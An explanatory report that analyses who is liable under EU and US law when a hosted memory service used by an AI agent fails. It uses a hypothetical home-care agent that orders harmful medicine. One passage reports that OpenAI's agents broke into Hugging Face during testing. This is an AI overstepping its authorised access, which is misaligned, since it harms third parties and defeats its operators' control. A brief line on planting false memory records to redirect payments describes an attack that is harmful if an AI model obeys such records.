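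The software firm might argue that customer 41 knew about her allergy and should have read the packet. Her own fault can reduce or eliminate her compensation. The reduction would depend on what the reminder told her and how far the company had encouraged her to rely on it. A coordinator's failure to notice the order would not reduce her compensation, because the coordinator is a third party.

An injured person has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. In general, her right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

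### Which losses count

| Loss in the home-care case | Who suffered it | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment costs and lost income | Customer 41 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | Customer 41 | If national law compensates it |
| Anxiety that a doctor diagnoses as an illness | Customer 41 | Yes |
| Disclosure of her allergies to others | Customer 417 | No; possibly under data-protection law |
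| Unreturnable gloves and dressings | Home-care company | No |
| Corrupted customer records | Home-care company | No |

The Directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It removes the €500 threshold for property damage and bars countries from capping total compensation. It excludes property used exclusively for work, and any data used even partly for work. If a faulty agent ruined a self-employed carer's laptop, which she also used for personal tasks, she could claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it.

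In recital 22, the European Union explains that the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss without giving a separate reason, though the exclusion fits a law meant to protect people's health and property. Businesses can also divide financial losses between them by contract, which an injured patient cannot do. The exclusion is harder to defend for consumers, who have no claim under the Directive if an agent sends their savings to the wrong account. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan has told customers who give an agent their bank login that they must bear such losses.

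The home-care company has to claim for its gloves and dressings under its contract with the software firm. If that contract limits the firm's liability, the Directive does not override the limit, because Article 15 forbids such limits only on claims by the injured person. The company has no contract with the memory provider, so a claim against the provider would usually require proof of carelessness under national law. Some countries rarely compensate purely financial loss in such claims.

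Customer 41 may also have a claim against the company, for example under her care contract, because the Directive does not affect such national claims. If the company pays her, it does not automatically gain a right of recourse under Article 14, which is for companies that are themselves liable under the Directive. However, the company or her health insurer may be able to take over her claim if national law or a contract transfers it.

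### Customer 41's claim when volunteers wrote the memory

Suppose instead that the software firm runs a free memory library, written by volunteers, on its own machines, and a fault in the library's search filter returns customer 417's record. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so customer 41 cannot claim from the volunteers.

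She can still claim her whole loss from the software firm, which is liable for the library's defects because it put the library into a commercial product. The firm has nobody to pass the cost on to, since the volunteers are not liable under the Directive and open-source licences almost always disclaim liability.

If the software firm went bankrupt, she could still claim from the memory provider if its hosted service was defective. If the defect was in the volunteers' library, she might have nobody left to claim from, unless the model was also defective. Countries may set up compensation funds for such cases, but the Directive does not require them.

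She would be even worse off if the home-care company had added the library itself, outside the software firm's control. Neither the software firm nor the volunteers would then be liable for the library's defects. She would have to show either that the agent itself was defective, perhaps because it accepted records without checking whose they were, or that the home-care company had been careless.

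Mem0's library is a harder case, because a company gives it away and sells a hosted version of it. Under recital 14, software is commercial if people pay for it or provide personal data that is used for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. But the Directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. Januschewsky, who builds software for his own small business, suspects that the commercial setting matters more than the price, and the Directive's wording supports this view. If a court agreed, companies that release free libraries to attract paying customers would be liable for them, while volunteers who publish identical code would not.

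Liability for an ordering skill from an unknown author would be just as uncertain. If the author is a hobbyist, the Directive does not apply. If the author is a business, the marketplace may be a distributor. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of the injured person's request. Marketplaces that let anyone publish under an invented name may struggle to identify either.

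### Recovering the money from the memory provider

Once the software firm has compensated customer 41, it may seek recourse from the memory provider if the provider is also liable. National law determines how they share the cost. The presumptions in Article 10 are for people claiming compensation, so the firm probably cannot rely on them and would have to prove that the service failed. The missing search log hardly affected customer 41's claim against the firm, but without it the firm could be unable to prove the failure and have to bear the whole loss.

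The firm may also have waived this right in the contract. Article 12 lets a manufacturer agree not to seek recourse from a small software maker. Under EU definitions, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. The software maker must have been small when it placed the component on the market, so a memory start-up that later outgrows these limits keeps the protection for that component.

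The waiver never affects the injured person. It is meant to support innovation by small software makers. In the home-care case, though, it could shift the cost from one small company to another, since the software firm may also have only 20 staff. A developer that agrees to a waiver should at least ask for a lower price or better logs in return.

The Directive is less clear about what larger providers can agree to. Under Recital 54, small enterprises should be able to obtain the waiver, which might imply that others cannot. However, the Directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law and bans limits on liability only when they apply to injured people. A large memory provider will probably cap recourse in its standard terms, and courts will have to decide whether the cap is enforceable.

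### Duties to check and list components

The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties that apply before any harm occurs. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that builds third-party components into a product, including free software written by volunteers, must exercise due diligence so that the components do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and deal with it in its own product.

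Volunteers' code is hard to check if the volunteers have no time to answer questions. Article 25 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) therefore allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. These would give a developer more evidence of security than a project's popularity does, but they would have the same weaknesses as other attestations.

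The Act also requires the manufacturer to keep an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies. The minimum elements from CISA and its partners cover every level. The SBOM goes in the technical documentation, which authorities can request and the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers. An SBOM that met the Act's minimum could still leave out the hosted memory service, so a buyer has to ask for the fuller record in the contract.

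These duties can affect compensation, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect. Chambers cautions that breaching a purely formal requirement will typically not be enough. A missing SBOM may be such a breach, since the list would not have stopped the agent from ordering aspirin. Shipping a memory server that accepts commands without a login is different, because the Act requires secure default settings and the open access could directly cause the damage.

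Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to sign a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools, services and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement would cover a hosted memory service used in such a system. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model.

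An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under other EU laws. An agent that orders supplies and sends reminders is probably not high-risk. If it chose remedies for individual patients, it might count as a medical device and be subject to the later date.

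The agreement does not have to settle who pays for a failure, but a developer could use it to obtain the evidence it would need for recourse, such as search logs and notice of changes. The law gives the developer of an ordinary agent no such leverage, so that developer has to bargain for the same terms.

### The dispute over AI liability rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped people and businesses suing over careless conduct under national law by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output.

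*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026 in which the withdrawal came up again. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the proposal a big mistake and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Testing had become a concern because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

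Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, whose side wants less regulation, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had also said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The centre-right is itself divided. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law.

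Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. The AI Act sets safety duties and fines, but the fines do not go to the people who were hurt. The case for waiting to see how existing rules work is stronger for the Product Liability Directive, which no court has yet applied to an agent. That Directive also weakens van Sparrentak's comparison, because from 9 December the maker of a defective agent faces much the same liability under it as the maker of a defective charger.

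The supporters' case is stronger for harm that the Directive does not cover. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive because it is a company, and a developer can also defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. Reviving the 2022 proposal would change less for the home-care company. The proposal could make it easier to show that the memory provider's carelessness caused the wrong order, but it left each country to decide which losses count. In a country that does not compensate purely financial loss, the company would still have to pay for the gloves.

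## Claims and contracts in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the European Directive. Each state has its own rules on injuries and contracts, which its courts developed largely case by case, so a claim that succeeds in one state can fail in another. If the home-care company were American, customer 41 would have better prospects than the company. She suffered a physical injury, so she could sue firms she has no contract with. The company only lost money and might have only its contracts to rely on.

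### Four routes to compensation

Negligence is the most general route. Under the test in a California Legislature bill analysis, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. A developer or user of AI is therefore liable if its oversight or deployment falls below a reasonable standard. Customer 41 could argue that the home-care company let an agent order medicines without anyone checking, that the software firm never tested whether the memory kept customers apart, or that the provider released a faulty search.

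She would have to prove each firm's carelessness separately, but American procedure makes evidence easier to get. Her lawyers can demand documents from the firms she sues. They can also subpoena firms she doesn't sue, including the memory provider, which they couldn't do under the European disclosure rule.

Product liability can make a seller pay without proof of carelessness, but courts developed it for physical goods and disagree about whether it covers software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use like an instrument, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's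 chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

A memory search that returns the wrong customer's record resembles a faulty instrument, while a service that accurately returns a false claim from a product review is closer to the mushroom guide.

Agency law makes an employer liable for what its employees do at work. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent under that law, and a court would probably treat it as the company's tool. Nearly every state has also adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions that lets software make a binding contract without human review. The home-care company therefore probably has to pay its supplier for the latex-free gloves. The company is not normally liable for the memory provider's carelessness, because the provider is an independent contractor, but it is liable for its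 own carelessness in choosing or supervising its suppliers.

Contract law enforces what the parties promised each other. In this case, Customer 41 has a contract with the home-care company, which has one with the software firm, which has one with the memory provider.

### When the maker of a part is liable

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law in Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 5 of its 1998 Restatement on product liability sets out the component parts doctrine. A business that sells a component is liable for harm to people or property in either of these situations:

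- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A company that sells sound screws is therefore not liable for a badly designed ladder, unless it helped to design the ladder.

If the memory provider's software mishandled a correct path and returned customer 417's record, the component was defective in itself, assuming the court accepts that a hosted service is a product. That is a bigger assumption than in Europe, because services are not products under the Restatement.

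As in Europe, customer 41 could still argue that the service's design was defective if the software firm left out the slash. Under the Restatement, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as adding the slash automatically, would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The provider could reply that some developers want to search a whole group of customers at once.

Her other argument would be that the provider took part in the integration. Selling a standard service through a website is not substantial participation, and the Restatement's commentary says that technical advice about a component is not enough by itself. The provider would be more likely to be liable if its engineers had designed the home-care agent's folder structure for a fee. A large customer may get that kind of help, so the provider could face more liability for an agent it helped build than for one whose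 developer relied only on the documentation.

A memory service influences the finished product more than a screw does, since it selects text for the model every time the agent runs. But the test under the doctrine is who took part in designing the product, which is different from running a service afterwards. A court would have to extend the doctrine to treat each memory search as participation.

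The doctrine is harder to apply to an agent that picks plugins while it works. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the doctrine assumes fixed components that someone chose in advance. If an agent combines parts from several companies by itself, a court has to decide whether the agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts the developer never specified.

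This difficulty mostly affects claims about integration. A plugin author can hardly have participated in designing a combination that did not exist until the agent made it. A plugin that is itself dangerously faulty is still defective, whenever the agent found it, although section 5 covers only businesses and would not apply to a hobbyist. A claim against the agent's developer may not depend on the question of assembly either, because the injured person could argue that an agent that orders medicine using unreviewed plugins has a defective design, whichever plugin it chooses.

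### What California's AB 316 leaves open

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Labour unions supported the bill, and the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

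*California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a lawyers' commentary on Mondaq, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". That description is fair, since the law creates no new right to compensation and expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

In the home-care case, the software firm could not argue in its defense that the agent decided on its own to buy the cold remedy. It could still argue that the memory provider sent the wrong record, and the provider could answer that the firm had left out the slash. AB 316 does not affect either argument, because both concern another company's fault.

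Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which of them loses the defence. The wording seems to deny it to any of them that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused the harm. But she is right about the broader problem of dividing responsibility, because a court has little basis for deciding how much each company contributed if nobody recorded what passed between the systems. She proposes mandatory logs of every handover between agents and a way to identify each agent's developer.

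Under California's existing general rule, each of several careless defendants is liable for all of the injured person's financial losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of her pain and suffering. Other states divide the loss differently, and in some of them customer 41 would not recover a bankrupt firm's share.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would create more uniform rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the bill would class AI systems as products and let people bring product-liability claims in federal court. This would settle much of the argument over whether software is a product.

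The legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, adds that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. That provision would benefit the home-care company. It would also benefit customer 41, because the deployer would stay in the case if the developer had gone bankrupt.

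The U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025) could also affect contracts. The bill has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", and its heading on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A memory provider would first have to count as the developer of an AI system. A service whose model writes memory records might qualify, but a plain database probably would not.

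None of this is law. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined as sponsors in March 2026, but by the summer the bill had not left the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate then, so someone else would have to lead a new attempt.

### The economic loss rule

Because Customer 41 was injured, she can bring a negligence claim against a firm she has never dealt with. The home-care company usually cannot, because it lost only the price of some gloves it could not return. Under the economic loss rule, a business that has lost only money generally has to rely on its contract and cannot sue for negligence or a defective product.

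The rule exists because businesses can agree in advance on who will bear a loss and set their prices accordingly. If a customer could avoid a contract's liability limit by suing for negligence over the same failure, the limit would offer little protection. This reasoning is weaker when a small company clicks "accept" on standard terms, or when the loss comes from a supplier further along the chain whose terms the company has never seen.

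States apply the rule differently. Some use it mainly in product cases, and many allow a claim if the defendant broke a duty independent of the contract, such as the duty not to commit fraud. In a state that applies the rule strictly, the home-care company could claim only from the software firm, and the firm would have to claim from the memory provider under a separate contract. Any liability cap in the company's contract with the firm limits what the company can recover, even if the memory provider was entirely to blame.

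### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

No American court has yet ruled on a failure like the one in the home-care case. The closest large dispute concerns CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software protects companies' computers from attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million of its customers' Windows machines. The supplier of a hosted memory service could likewise make a remote change that causes its customers' systems to fail.

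Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, claiming losses of more than $500 million. Its claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud, product liability and computer trespass (using someone's computer without permission). Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so it argued that CrowdStrike had no authority to install this one.

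Before the first ruling, Delta withdrew its product-liability claim. The case will therefore not settle whether a supplier's faulty update is a defective product.

CrowdStrike asked the judge to dismiss Delta's lawsuit. According to NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike argued that Georgia's economic loss rule prevents Delta from turning a contract dispute into negligence and similar claims. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass continue. She relied partly on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

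News reports disagree about whether the judge dismissed Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* say she did. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says she allowed a narrower version, about a promise not to introduce an unauthorised "back door". The ruling, as CRN quotes it, fits The Star's account better, because it rejects claims about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022.

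Delta also gave general reasons not to apply the economic loss rule, but they did not persuade Ellerbe. According to Transportation Today, she noted that both companies were successful and sophisticated and could have agreed to avoid the rule. The rule may not bar the surviving claims if Delta can show that CrowdStrike broke a duty outside the contract, which is one reason the trespass claim matters.

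The contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect and consequential losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects any damages to stay in the single-digit millions. Courts in many states will not enforce such a limit against a party that was grossly negligent, meaning that its carelessness went far beyond an ordinary mistake. If Delta proves gross negligence, it may recover much more.

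The ruling decided only that Delta's allegations were good enough for the case to continue, and Georgia sets a low bar for that. The two sides have since been collecting evidence from each other, and CrowdStrike wrote in its quarterly report for the period to April 2026 that this stage was still under way, nearly two years after the outage. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems for its slow recovery, an argument that would reduce any award if the court accepted it. United and American were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five.

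CrowdStrike (2025) announced in June that a federal court in Texas had dismissed a case airline passengers brought directly against the company, because a federal airline law overrides such claims. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. That law is specific to airlines and would not affect customer 41.

Delta could make the trespass claim because it had declined automatic updates. A company that rents an agent memory service usually accepts whatever version the provider is running, so it would have no similar refusal to cite unless its contract let it decline updates.

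### What a liability cap leaves

Suppose customer 41 wins $500,000 from the software firm, and the firm then proves that the memory provider caused the whole accident. The firm pays the provider $500 a month, and their contract caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees. The firm can recover at most $6,000 (12 × $500), or 1.2% of its loss, and must bear the other $494,000 itself. For the cap to cover the full loss, the monthly fee would have to be about $41,700.

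The firm may not get even the $6,000, because most of these contracts also exclude consequential losses, and the provider could argue that compensation paid to somebody else's customer is a consequential loss. Customer 41 never signed the contract, so the cap does not limit her claim against the provider. But if she sues only the software firm, the cap limits how much of the cost the firm can pass on to the provider.

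Caps on damages vary between contracts. A decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware describes a contract between the companies Milhaus and Chatham, with an initial term of three years. It excluded consequential losses and capped other damages at the total fees due under the agreement, with three exceptions. On the same terms, the software firm could recover up to $18,000, still only 3.6% of its loss. Exceptions to a cap can therefore be worth far more than a longer period of fees.

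Law firms often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability. The figure comes from TermScout, a company that analyses and certifies contracts, and became widely known through a Stanford Law School blog in 2025. It does not measure how large the caps are, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether the cap in a particular offer is unusually low.

Warranties and indemnities may also promise less than they seem to. A warranty is a promise about the product, and an indemnity is a promise to cover a loss, often from a third party's lawsuit against the customer. According to its report to investors, CrowdStrike usually warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and work materially as documented. Its indemnity generally covers claims that its products infringe a third party's intellectual property. A memory provider's indemnity with that scope would cover a competitor's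 patent suit but not a suit by customer 41 over aspirin.

If the memory provider promises to follow its documentation, and the documentation says that a path ending in a slash returns only that customer's records, then returning customer 417's record for another customer's path is a breach of contract. The software firm should save a dated copy of the documentation when it signs, because the provider can edit it later.

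### JPMorgan's terms for customers' agents

Some companies that deal with other people's agents now assign the risk in advance. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who uses an AI agent on the bank's systems responsible for the agent's errors, even if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The agent must identify itself and label its traffic, and the bank may block it at any time.

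The agent must also answer truthfully when asked whether it is human. *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, a post by the security company PromptArmor, argues that a language model cannot guarantee this, so even a careful customer could break the terms.

Hong (2026), in *You don’t want rogue agents*, reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. In November, Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026) reported that five banks, including PNC and Citizens, were changing their terms so that whoever authorises an agent bears the cost of its errors. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) links the warnings to tighter rules on third-party access to accounts.

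Federal law normally limits how much a consumer loses to an unauthorised electronic payment from their account. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, argues that the limit may not apply to payments made by AI agents. It compares the situation to a customer giving a bank card to a friend, who then buys more than they agreed. The customer may have to bear that loss because they handed over the card.

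The comparison is reasonable for an agent that misunderstands an instruction. It is weaker when a stranger plants a false record in the agent's memory to redirect a payment, since the customer never gave the stranger anything. A bank's terms also cannot take away rights that the federal law gives consumers, so a court may have to decide where the law applies. The law does not cover business accounts, so the home-care company could not use this protection in any case.

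JPMorgan's clause divides losses between the bank and its customer. It does not prevent the customer from claiming from the agent's developer or its memory provider, but those companies probably have their own caps. If a medical supplier adopted similar wording, the home-care company would have little chance of returning the gloves.

### What insurance covers

Insurance could pay for losses that a capped contract does not, but different policies cover different parts of the home-care accident:

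| Policy | What it usually covers | Possible gap in the home-care case |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries to other people | An exclusion for generative AI, or for professional services |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that a firm's software or service failed | An exclusion for physical injury |
| Cyber | Attacks, data breaches and some outages, sometimes including a supplier's | No attack and no outage took place |

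The software firm could hold all three policies and still find that none of them pays for customer 41's injury.

Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a general liability policy does not cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI. Because the exclusion is optional, one company may be covered for a claim that another company's otherwise similar policy excludes. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected.

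A policy that covers a supplier's failure can still lead to a dispute. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer told a federal court it owes United Airlines nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because other parties have already compensated the airline in full. CrowdStrike, by contrast, told investors that its own insurance would entirely cover the settlements it had offered to some customers, though it described the amount as immaterial.

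An insurer that pays a claim may pursue the supplier to recover the money. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) describes a February ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court that revived two lawsuits against the software company Blackbaud. Insurers had paid Blackbaud's customers after a ransomware attack and wanted to recover the money under the customers' contracts. An insurer that takes over a contract claim normally takes over its limits too. A $6,000 cap in the memory contract would therefore also limit what the software firm's insurer could recover, so the insurer may ask about the cap before setting a price.

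The most useful question the software firm can ask its broker is which policy would pay for the injury if the agent ordered the wrong medicine because a supplier's memory service returned the wrong record, with no attacker involved. The firm should get the answer in writing.

### What to ask a memory provider for

A very large buyer can impose its own conditions. In *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws* (2026), a letter to its suppliers, JPMorgan Chase says that their AI systems must meet the relevant laws, including requirements that affect design. A software firm that pays $500 a month will usually have to accept the provider's standard contract, and even Delta signed one with a liability cap.

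The table lists the terms worth asking for. The last column is a judgement about bargaining power, since nobody has published a good survey of the terms small buyers of agent memory get.

| Term | What the software firm should ask for | What a small buyer can probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | A separate, higher cap, such as $1 million, for mixing up customers, exposing records or failing to delete them | Rarely more than the standard cap |
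| Warranty | The service keeps customers' records apart and deletes them as documented | A general promise to follow the documentation |
| Indemnity | The provider pays claims from people whom its faults injure | Intellectual property claims only |
| Evidence | Search logs for at least a year, preserved on request after an accident | Whatever history the product already exports |
| Audit | A current outside report that covers accurate processing, and permission to run tests | The existing report, and tests on the firm's own account |
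| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice before changes to how the service writes, searches or deletes records | A mailing list, and the right to cancel |
| Notice of incidents | A warning within 24 hours, with the dates and accounts affected | Notice "without undue delay", or what the law requires |
| Exit | Export of every record with its source, followed by deletion | Export of the records, perhaps without their sources |
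| Insurance | Proof that the provider has cover for injuries its service causes | A certificate that names the policies, if the firm asks before signing |

The firm should use its limited bargaining power to secure evidence and notice of changes, because a higher liability cap helps little if the firm cannot prove who was at fault for the accident. A provider can grant these terms at little expense, and they help with every later claim, including a gross negligence claim that might not be subject to the cap.

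The firm should also compare its contracts. If it promises the home-care company up to $1 million but can recover only $6,000 from the memory provider, it is insuring the provider's mistakes without charging for it. The firm can lower its cap, raise its price or buy insurance for the difference. The home-care company would want to check the firm's cap for the same reason.

If the provider refuses, the firm can often get some of the same protection by changing the agent. It can keep its own log of searches, check the customer number on every record, and set a spending limit on the ordering account. Requiring a coordinator to approve each medicine order would take some of the home-care company's staff time, but the memory provider would not have to agree to it.

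## Who should answer for a memory provider's failure

In the contract example, the software firm paid $500,000 to customer 41 and recovered at most $6,000 from the memory provider that had caused the accident. That result may be legal, but it gives the provider very little reason to prevent the next accident. The firm that should pay an injured person first may not be the one that should ultimately bear the loss, so the two questions need separate answers.

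### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

Economists who study accident law usually start with prevention. *Legal Theory*, an introduction from the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, explains that people weigh the cost of a precaution against the accidents it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand turned this comparison into a legal test, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

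In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that a court should decide only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, known as the cheapest or least-cost avoider, would pay whether or not it was careless. Calabresi thought this would be easier for courts than working out the right precaution themselves.

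Suppose the memory provider has 500 customers like the software firm, each paying $500 a month. Thoroughly testing whether the service keeps people's records apart costs the provider $200,000 a year and covers every customer. If each customer ran an equally thorough test for $30,000, together they would spend $15 million. The quick test with two invented customers costs far less but can miss many faults. Suppose also that, without thorough testing, the service causes two accidents a year as costly as customer 41's, and that testing prevents 80% of such losses.

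| Who tests | Cost of testing | Remaining accident losses | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The provider | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Every customer | $15,000,000 | $200,000 | $15,200,000 |

If developers had to bear these losses, they still would not test, because testing would cost each of them $30,000 and save an average of $1,600. The accidents would continue at the developers' expense. A provider that had to bear the losses would test, because testing would cost it $200,000 and save it $800,000.

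Under any liability rule, the 500 customers could in theory each pay the provider $400 to run the test. But each would prefer the others to pay, and none could easily check that the provider had run it.

The economist Mario Rizzo doubted that courts can identify which party could have avoided a harm at the lowest cost. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he argued that technology changes too quickly for anyone to know the relevant costs, and preferred a simple rule that whoever causes harm pays for it. Agent memory does change quickly, but when one party's precaution costs 75 times less than the alternative, a court can choose correctly even if its cost estimates are badly wrong.

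Besides cost, accountability should depend on whether a party had some control over the failure and some way of knowing about it. The party should also be able to pay, because a claim is worthless otherwise. The table applies these tests to a fault in the provider's search.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Cost of prevention | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-care company | Can require approval of orders | Knows its customers but not the memory software | Staff time on every order | Limited |
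| Software firm | Chose the service; can check each record it receives | Sees its own searches | $30,000 a year for a thorough test | Limited, unless insured |
| Memory provider | Writes and runs the search | Can see faults across all accounts | $200,000 a year for all 500 customers | $3 million annual revenue |
| Marketplace | None over the search | Knows plugin publishers and versions | Cannot prevent this fault | Varies |
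| Maker of the model or protocol | None over the search | Knows nothing about customer 41 | Cannot prevent this fault | Often high |
| Volunteers, if they wrote the search | Their own code | Little about who uses it | Often one fix for everyone | Usually none |

### The developer pays first

The best argument for making the developer pay is that customer 41 can find the developer. She has probably never heard of the memory provider, while the software firm chose the service and sold the finished agent. European product liability law largely takes this approach. Srinivasan suggests a version of it for systems in which one agent hands work to others, where courts would presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. She also lists joint and several liability and division by fault as options. Joint and several liability would suit customer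 41 better than a presumption, because the software firm could not reject her claim by blaming its supplier.

The deployer, the home-care company, is even easier to find. It decided that nobody needed to approve medicine orders and should answer for that decision, but it could not have inspected the search. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control. A coordinator who had clicked "approve" on an order that looked normal would have been easy to blame.

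*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects to holding one member of a supply chain wholly responsible when several contributed to the result. Suppliers may keep risks confidential or fail to notice them, and some risks appear only when the parts interact. This is a good argument against leaving the final loss with the developer, but a weaker one against making the developer pay first, because an injured person's hospital bills have to be paid while the companies argue over who is responsible.

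The developer-first rule therefore depends on recourse. With a cap of $6,000 per accident, the provider would face claims of only $12,000 a year, so it would not run a $200,000 test that would save it $9,600. But partial recourse could be enough to change that decision. The test would pay for itself if developers could recover more than $125,000 per accident, a quarter of the loss.

### The provider answers directly

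*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct. A register would show who controls each layer, and that party would be liable if the layer failed. Under this rule, customer 41 could claim from the memory provider for a faulty search without first persuading a court that a hosted service is a product.

The economic argument is similar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to argue that when several parties can reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in reducing it. According to the paper, the person who approves an agent's last step is now exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory layer that caused the error is not. The paper also says that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability for each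 layer. This slightly overstates the gap in Europe, where the new Directive covers component makers.

Another reason for direct liability is that the home-care company cannot see past the software firm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites work by Cobbe and colleagues on this "accountability horizon", the idea that firms see little of a supply chain beyond the companies they have contracts with. However, the provider's view is limited too. It may not know that one of its customers' agents orders medicine, in which case it cannot judge how much harm a wrong record could do. It could ask new customers what their agents do and charge more for risky uses.

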